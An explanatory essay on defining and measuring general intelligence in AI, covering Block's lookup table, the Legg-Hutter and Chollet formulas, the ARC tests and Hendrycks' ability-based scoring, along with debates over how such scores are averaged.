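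Hanoch Ben-Yami defends behaviourism more directly in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, so Block's example supports a kind of behaviourism. The machine's behaviour might reveal what it is, since it can't discuss this morning's news if its programmers finished their list last year. Block had replied that a system can be intelligent without knowing the news, as a castaway would be. He also extended the machine to a robot with a stored response to every possible series of sights, sounds and touches. If such a robot is possible, it could look at a newspaper and say something apt about it, and it is hard to see what behaviour would distinguish it from a person.

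### Three ways to choose a chess move

Chess endgame tablebases are real examples of the kind of lookup table Block imagined. They store the outcome, with best play, of every position that has only a few pieces left. Their makers start from the checkmates and work backwards to find the positions from which a player can force one. The Syzygy tablebase, which has covered all positions with up to seven pieces since 2018, contains more than 400 trillion positions in about 17 terabytes. To choose a move, a program looks up the position that each legal move would lead to and picks the move with the best outcome. It computes almost nothing and never makes a mistake in the positions the table covers, but the table has no positions with eight pieces.

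Some wins in seven-piece chess tablebases take more than 500 moves, and no grandmaster thought of them. A mechanical procedure filled in the table, much as McDermott imagined for a table of Aunt Bertha's replies. Few people would call looking up these moves intelligent play, which supports Block's claim that a table's simple processing counts against its intelligence, and not just its use of answers that people worked out.

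A search engine such as Deep Blue or its modern successor Stockfish stores far less. It has the rules, a way of scoring positions and usually some opening moves, and it finds the rest by searching during the game. This lets it play from positions that have never occurred before, but it also means that it sometimes misjudges a position.

Ruoss, Delétang, Medapati and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, built a program that chooses chess moves without explicitly examining any replies. They had the chess engine Stockfish score the legal moves in each position from 10 million games on the website Lichess, which produced about 15 billion scored moves, and trained a neural network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the scores. In play, the program chose the legal move that the network scored highest. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people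 on Lichess, though engines that search still play better.

The network had more than 50 scored moves to learn for every adjustable number, so it can't have stored them all as separate entries. Games also soon reach positions that nobody has played before. It must have stored something more general, which it applied to each position. Its ability to judge moves came from Stockfish's scores, rather as Jones's moves came from the grandmasters, but unlike Jones, it could keep playing without its source. The network may also have looked ahead internally in some way, but we can't tell from its rating alone.

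Judging by these systems, the difference between storing and computing seems to be one of degree. A program that uses a tablebase still has to compare a few entries, and one that searches ahead relies on stored knowledge to score positions. They differ most clearly in how they handle cases that nobody prepared in advance.

### Are language models lookup tables?

In 2026, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the lookup table to challenge claims about language models. He was commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about a *Nature* article that argued current systems have general intelligence, starting from a common definition based on the cognitive tasks a system can do. Maudlin objected that a large enough table could do any task that involves typing, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

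He also answered the charge that it is biased to judge machines and people differently. When a person says something clever, we know that a human brain produced it and reasonably assume that it did so much as our own would, but we have no such knowledge about a machine. He compared this to buying apples. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been working hard to make imitations.

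A commenter asked him whether good enough results alone could ever persuade him. He said no, and added that language models *prove* an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe.

Maudlin reasonably holds that what we know about a machine's origins should affect what we conclude from its answers. But his last remark assumes that language models are unintelligent, and the lookup table can't support that assumption. It shows only that some possible system replies well without intelligence. To put language models in the same class, he needs a separate argument about how they work. He would also have to explain how similar to us a system must be to count as intelligent, since Block's Martians are intelligent although their minds work very differently from ours.

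The obvious reply to Maudlin is that language models handle inputs they have not stored, and Shieber's method shows that they must. Suppose the numbers in a language model fill a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A lookup table of that size could cover only about 43 bits of conversation, less than nine words. People routinely type longer questions and get sensible answers.

But language models store a lot of text. Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, though the largest models they tested had not memorised most of the books. A good answer to an old exam question, or to a question about a famous text, may therefore be little more than recall.

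In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured models' capacity for memorisation. They first trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers then trained models on increasing amounts of ordinary text. The models memorised the text until they reached this capacity, then memorised less about individual passages and relied more on patterns that many passages share.

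New problems can also help show whether a system is just recalling answers from its training data. The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school-age mathematicians, keep each year's problems secret until the event. In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six, according to the competition's graders. The solutions can't have been in its training data, although it may have seen many similar problems, as the human contestants had.

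Someone who agrees with Maudlin can accept all this and still say that language models combine remembered patterns in a way that falls short of intelligence. This objection is much more plausible than comparing the models to a lookup table. But it concerns a system that computes answers to new questions, and Block's toaster is little help in judging such a system.

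## Measuring generality by range of tasks and speed of learning

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of ideal learners, did not see Block's lookup table as a problem for definitions based on performance. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they wrote that they did not care whether a machine used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided it could solve a huge range of problems. They compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence, condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that definition into a formula.

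### Legg and Hutter's formula

An agent, in their sense, is anything that acts, and an environment is anything it interacts with, such as a game or a puzzle. In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. It does best by always guessing one, unless the coins are heavily biased. A good learner eventually notices such a bias and changes its guess.

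The agent's score adds up its rewards in all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
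- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.

The formula needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

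Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 4 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. A specialist that gets the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the other two scores 0.25. A generalist that gets 0.5 in all three scores 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625), or about 0.22. The specialist scores higher because the simplest environment has more weight than the other two combined.

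So the formula doesn't always give broader systems higher scores. Legg and Hutter nevertheless expected Deep Blue to score very low, because chess needs a much longer program than the simplest environments. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add only about 1 part in 10³⁰¹ to the score. They ranked Deep Blue below an elementary learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

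Legg and Hutter's measure also gives little weight to nearly everything that people do, because environments for tasks such as cooking and office work take long programs to describe. An agent's score therefore depends mostly on toy environments, such as one that rewards it for alternating between "up" and "down". Legg and Hutter admitted that they didn't know how well a human would score, and wondered whether some learning programs might do about as well.

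### How the score depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Chess takes a long program in most languages, but would take a very short one in a language with a built-in chess command. Suppose that on another reference machine, the three environments in the example have programs of 4, 3 and 2 bits instead of 2, 3 and 4. The specialist's score falls to about 0.06 while the generalist's stays at 0.22, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent behaves differently.

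Legg and Hutter thought the choice of reference machine would not matter much. Any reference machine can run programs for any other if it has a translator, so changing machines alters K by no more than the translator's length. Such a fixed difference is harmless for many purposes, but here K is an exponent. A two-bit difference divided the specialist's score by four, and a hundred-bit difference would change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

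Hutter later helped show how bad the problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that rule gets almost the highest possible score. Their proof describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but permanently stops giving reward once the agent deviates. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has such a short program that it outweighs the others, so deviating is hardly ever worthwhile. Similarly, a theoretical agent that gets the top score on one machine can come close to the bottom on another.

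Leike and Hutter showed that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and penalizes anything different. If we avoid weighting the environments and instead require a more intelligent agent to meet this condition, we can therefore never rank one agent above another.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter called them unnatural. If the machine were an ordinary programming language, an agent that does nothing would not get a high score. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. The formula can't provide an absolute scale of intelligence because somebody first has to decide which environments count as simple.

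*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor on which the weights depend. Another objection is that no general method exists for calculating K. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

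### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Some critics thought that the "no free lunch" theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, made universal intelligence impossible. According to the theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem has the same weight.

For example, a learner might see three red cards and have to guess whether each of the next three is red or black. There are eight possible sequences. Guessing "all red" gets three cards right in one sequence, two right in three sequences, one right in three and none right in one, for an average of 1.5. Every other guess has the same average. The first three cards don't help, because all eight sequences count equally, including those that break the pattern.

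The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that beats its rivals across all possible problems while assuming nothing about them, but a learner can still do better than others on a very wide range of problems in a world with regularities. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because it gives simple environments more weight. They are right, but their reply relies on the same preference for simplicity that makes their scores depend on the reference machine.

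In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that learning from data always requires assumptions about it. People are born with some, such as the assumption that objects still exist when hidden. He thought that people learn so quickly because of these assumptions, and that the assumptions also limit what people can learn.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

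Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says that human intelligence is specialised. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. LeCun and three co-authors answered them in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. They take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They deny that people have either ability.

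Their main reply is that people never have unlimited time, memory or attention. Within those limits, we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and we think our intelligence is general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

But most of that space is a poor test of generality. One example is learning a rule that answers yes or no to every possible string of 300 bits. There are about 10⁹⁰ such strings, and nearly all of the possible rules have no pattern, so learning one would mean storing a separate answer for each string, which would take more atoms than the observable universe has. If failing at such tasks makes humans specialised, then every possible physical system is specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes a person from Deep Blue.

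Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault, since "given enough time, memory and data" allows almost anything. Legg and Hutter pointed out that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, because trying a vast number of possible answers might eventually work.

Problems that have a pattern but that people are still bad at are better evidence for LeCun, and Chollet gives several examples. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a flat map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route. They solve packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Evolution plausibly explains these differences, since our ancestors had to find their way across land and never moved through four dimensions.

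Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because ordinary computers beat him easily. This shows that even the best human players fall well short of what is possible in chess. It is weaker evidence about the range of tasks humans can learn, since Carlsen could also learn plumbing or Portuguese.

Chollet's own position lies between the two. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved for life on the African savanna but can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, though it would be useless on Venus. He concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it is consistent if generality comes in degrees, as height does. Both sides could then agree that people can handle far more kinds of problems than any chess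 program, but far from all computable ones. They would still disagree about what researchers should try to build.

### The case for specialists that learn quickly

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up AGI as its goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as AI that can learn to surpass people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks, because a list of skills to test would never end.

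They argue for specialisation on the grounds that resources are limited, so a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should do better at it than a system that divides the same capacity among many. They cite AlphaFold, which was designed to predict the shapes of proteins and made dramatic progress at it. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at each, if the tasks compete for the same capacity. They conclude that an AI that predicts protein shapes should not also do household chores such as laundry.

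They concede that learning one task can help with another when the two share a common structure. Whether a broad system loses to a specialist therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common, which the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't establish. Proteins and laundry are a convenient example because they seem to share so little, whereas translation and summarising have much more in common.

The proposal also requires a good deal of generality. A system that could learn to beat people at anything they do would satisfy many definitions of AGI. The proposal makes most sense if the learning system is broad, while what it learns for each job can be narrow. It doesn't specify which tasks count as useful. It also needs to specify whether "speed" means hours, examples or computing power, since a faster computer can learn in less time without learning any better.

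### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet had already proposed a more precise measure of learning. He argued that developers can "buy" skill at almost any task without making a system more intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

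intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Skill is how well the system does the task after training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the system must go beyond what worked in training. It is 0 if the simplest program that handles the training examples also handles the test. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. The full formula also gives more weight to valuable tasks and averages over different kinds of training a system might have.

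Suppose two programs learn a new game whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both, and both reach a skill of 0.8. The first began with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.3, so its score is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The second began with 0.4 and needed 1.2, so its score is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 + 1.2), or 0.25. Experience can exceed 1 because information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again each time it recurs. If the second program later played perfectly with no further practice, its score would rise only to about 0.31, so it would still be much less intelligent than the first by this definition, despite being the better player.

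Chollet's definition gives Deep Blue almost no credit for chess, since its engineers built in nearly everything it needed. Block's table would also get almost none, because it contains every answer from the start. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, could give an enormous table a high score. Because Chollet's definition depends on where a system's skill came from, it can explain why the table seems unintelligent without requiring a machine to think as people do.

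Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the "skill program" it produces. A trained game-playing network is only a skill program, and the intelligence lies in the process that trained it. He says a program that merely records an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency seems too strict. An experienced doctor who could no longer acquire new skills after an injury might still diagnose difficult cases as well as ever. Most people would say that she diagnoses intelligently, but Chollet would have to credit only the learning she did before the injury. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to learning efficiency, but treats efficient learning as one way of showing intelligence.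 Chollet wanted a useful definition and didn't claim to have found the one true definition.

Chollet's formula measures difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same practical weakness. Chollet's also requires someone to choose the tasks. He chose tasks that matter to people, and designed a test on which neither built-in knowledge nor practice should help much.

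### The ARC tests

The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. In one puzzle, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. In another, it is to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has up to three attempts to produce the exact "after" grid, including its size and the colour of every cell.

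Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old solutions shouldn't help. The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols and assume only what Chollet considers close to innate human knowledge, such as simple counting and the idea that things stay in one piece when they move. The organisers keep some puzzles secret for official scoring.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes two later versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same kind of grids but needs longer chains of reasoning. People spend about 300 seconds on each puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that people could solve. The human baseline of 100 per cent therefore means that every puzzle is humanly solvable, not that each person solved them all.

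ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click cells, but isn't told the rules or the aim. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. To make success by luck very unlikely, the developers had a program press keys at random up to a million times and required that it never finish any level after the first.

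Here too, people can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so a system that finishes a level by trying everything scores lower than one that quickly works out the rules. Thinking between moves does not count as an action. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the previous year's competition, expressed hope that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

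| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first competition | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Top competition result | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, the competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
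| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The scores up to March 2026 come from the foundation's paper, and the later ones from its pages *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a slightly higher figure for 2024, 55.5 per cent. It also notes that competition entrants had limited computing resources, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the big companies' models. The 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is only the best result under those limits.

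The methods changed along with the scores. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The best systems in 2024 adjusted their networks during the test, using the few examples in each puzzle. Language models that reason at length before answering came next, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. The foundation considers these the first language models to show any real ability to handle new problems, and says that models without this reasoning still do badly on ARC-AGI-1.

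The foundation also suspects that some of the later progress came from practice. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours, but in its reasoning the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This shows that its training data included ARC material, but not that it had practised on millions of puzzles, since the colour code is public.

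If models did practise on that scale, their percentages overstate their intelligence as Chollet defines it. A percentage measures skill, and it also reflects learning efficiency only if the puzzles are new to the system and its developers haven't prepared it for that type of puzzle.

The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3, where the best score on comparable terms rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in about six months. The foundation had written in the spring that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach". Astra's result is strong evidence against that claim for games of this kind, unless its training included a lot of practice on similar games.

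### Why Astra has two scores

The foundation published both of Astra's scores on the same day, and the difference between them comes from the harness rather than from progress over time. The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. The standard harness is the same for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, which is the text available to the model when it chooses its next move.

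Context is especially important in these games because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so a hundred turns produce over 400,000. If the harness discards what the model learned on level two, the model may have to learn it again on level five, and the extra moves lower its score. Better management of the record of earlier turns is probably why Astra did so much better, though the two totals don't show which feature made the difference.

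*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a September 2026 article on the news site The Next Web, is right about the gap of 37 percentage points, since the model was the same in both tests. But Astra achieved most of its higher score with the standard harness, and keeping good records doesn't by itself reveal the rules of a game. People also rely on memory when they play, and nobody lowers their scores because memory is separate from reasoning.

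Chollet's definition suggests a way to divide the credit. Anything developers supply in advance counts as prior knowledge, whether they put it in the network or in the software around it. A note-taking method that helps with any long task contains little information about these games, so a system that uses it deserves nearly full credit. A system given hints about how grid games usually work would deserve much less.

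The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare Astra with other models, because it tested them all with the same harness. The 99.9 per cent score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what Astra can do in practice, provided the product they use manages its context in the same way.

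## Measuring generality against human abilities

The ARC tests use one kind of problem to measure how well a system learns. Another approach is to list the abilities people have and check how many of them a machine matches. The list is finite, so researchers don't have to weight every possible environment as Legg and Hutter did, but they still have to choose the abilities and a rule for combining the results.

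### Two columns or five levels

Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted systems into a grid in 2023. Its rows compare a system's performance with that of people, and their narrow examples show what each level means:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems |
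| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish |

The grid has two columns for generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the headings, in which "narrow" covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks and "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A chess engine is therefore narrow, at level 4 or 5. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in the general column but only at level 1, "Emerging AGI", because a general system is rated at the level it reaches on *most* tasks, and ChatGPT was competent at only some.

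Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the systems of about 2024 were still at level 1 by this standard. They use the distinction between performance and generality, but replace the two columns with five levels of generality for AI agents. A language model is far above a chess engine, which is at the bottom of such a scale.

The extra levels matter most for systems between those two. A program that played chess, bridge and poker would share the narrow column with Stockfish, even though it could play three games instead of one. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* addresses this problem by adding a "broad" column in the middle, for complex tasks in several domains.

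The original definitions support a finer scale. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Morris and colleagues, who define generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". A range can be any size, so the definition gives no reason to limit generality to two values. It also makes generality depend on the threshold. If a language model writes passable letters in fifty languages and excellent ones in three, its range covers fifty languages when the threshold is passable writing but only three when it is excellent writing.

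A system's performance level (its row in the grid) is harder to determine than its generality (its column). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) endorses the explicit axis for generality but says that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. Calling a model "Competent AGI" would require comparing it with skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, says that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or reliably compare machines with people.

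### Ten abilities from a theory of human cognition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory has three layers: more than 80 narrow abilities (such as remembering pairs of words), a smaller number of broad abilities, and a single general factor at the top.

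According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They rearranged the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
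|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a short list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
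| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React as soon as a message appears | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in vision and hearing because the version Hendrycks and colleagues assessed could not take in pictures or sound. It scored zero in on-the-spot reasoning because it failed the problems it was given. By GPT-5, only long-term memory storage was still at zero. A model's training ends before people use it, so GPT-5 did not learn from its conversations as a person does. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and say developers hide it by giving the model enormous amounts of text to read each time, which is expensive and stops working when a task takes weeks.

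A low score doesn't always show which ability is missing. GPT-5 did poorly at finding the rule in a series of pictures, a task classed as reasoning. According to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI is coming in 2028"), the researchers thought the model might have had trouble seeing the pictures properly, since its reasoning about text was close to the human level.

The total is also easy to misread as a percentage of human ability. A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so many university graduates would presumably score lower. A task may also measure something different in a machine. A person asked to reverse a sequence of numbers has to remember it, whereas a language model still has the sequence in its input, like a person who can look at the page.

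The researchers described the tasks and invited other people to grade systems by hand, rather than producing a fixed, automatic test. Anyone could therefore score a newer model, but in August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still cited only the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Scores on other tests suggest that the newest models remain uneven. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating office procedures with many steps. These scores can't replace the missing entries in the table, because they don't show how Astra compares with people. A score of 41 per cent may be better or worse than an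 office worker's, depending on how hard the test is.

### How the averaging rule changes the score

Suppose a system scores 100 per cent in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 90 per cent. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

Hendrycks and colleagues saw the problem. They warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no memory storage would be badly impaired, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, went further and changed the formula, on the grounds that strength in one ability should not make up for a total lack of another. He used a family of averages:

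M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far high scores can compensate for low ones. When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which lets high scores compensate even less. As p falls further, M(p) approaches the system's lowest score. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

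| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57 for GPT-5's arithmetic mean.) GPT-5's geometric mean ought to be 0 too, because it scored zero for memory storage. It is 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of the full score, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. Fourati's measure therefore also depends heavily on the size of this floor, since GPT-5 would get about 39 with a floor of one per cent and about 4 with a floor of a trillionth.

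The way the list divides abilities matters just as much. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists sixteen broad abilities and counts long-term storage and retrieval as one, although later versions of the theory separate them. Averaging GPT-5's 0 per cent for storage and 40 per cent for retrieval into a single score of 20 per cent leaves nine abilities. Its arithmetic mean then rises slightly, from 57 to 61, while its geometric mean rises from 0 to about 54, with no floor applied and no change in the model.

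Fourati points out that a finer division has the reverse effect. GPT-5's 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of five narrower scores, one of which is zero. Their weighted geometric mean, again with the tiny floor, is only 19 per cent. The result of a rule that penalises zeros therefore depends heavily on how finely the abilities are divided.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10 and 18 per cent. But those results are percentages of coloured puzzles solved, while his measure is an average over ten abilities, so it is hard to see why the two should agree.

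His better argument is that abilities depend on each other. People with poor working memory have trouble reasoning, and a machine that forgets everything overnight can't run a long project, however good it is at mathematics. This is truer of some abilities than others. A deaf person may score close to zero in auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

Memory is a harder case. In 1953, Henry Molaison, an American man, had parts of his brain removed to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average, but he needed care for the rest of his life. An arithmetic mean of his scores across different abilities would understate this loss, while a geometric mean would be near zero despite everything he could still do.

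Another option is to drop averages and set a minimum for each ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a scale of this kind. A system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result there. If the threshold were 50 per cent in each of Hendrycks's ten abilities, GPT-5 would fail in five: working memory, both kinds of long-term memory, vision and speed. This rule is strict, but it makes clear why a system failed.

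### The general factor in people and in models

In people, the general factor at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory gives some reason to summarise mental ability with a single number. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as defining words and mentally rotating shapes. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed a general factor, *g*. It is a combination of test scores, weighted to capture as much as possible of what the tests have in common. In a typical set of tests, *g* accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people.

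Researchers have looked for a similar general factor in language models by treating each model like a person taking tests. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed public results for 1,232 models on one leaderboard and 88 on another, and reported that one factor explained 85 per cent of the variation. Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor again in 2024, using 591 models and 12 tests. But Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who studied 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023, found three factors rather than one, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

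A factor describes differences within a group, so the 85 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems that models have a general ability, perhaps a more unified one than ours. If a thousand models were identical, their scores wouldn't vary and there would be no factor, whatever abilities each model had.

The differences can also come from something outside the models, such as the amount of computation used to train them. Large cities have more dentists, restaurants and burglaries than small towns, so one factor, population, would summarise all three. Similarly, a developer who spends more on training usually gets a model that is better at nearly everything. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies, one of them Ilić and Gignac's, as finding that models' capabilities correlate strongly with training computation. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of the same few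 originals, so a sample of 1,232 models contains far fewer than 1,232 independent cases.

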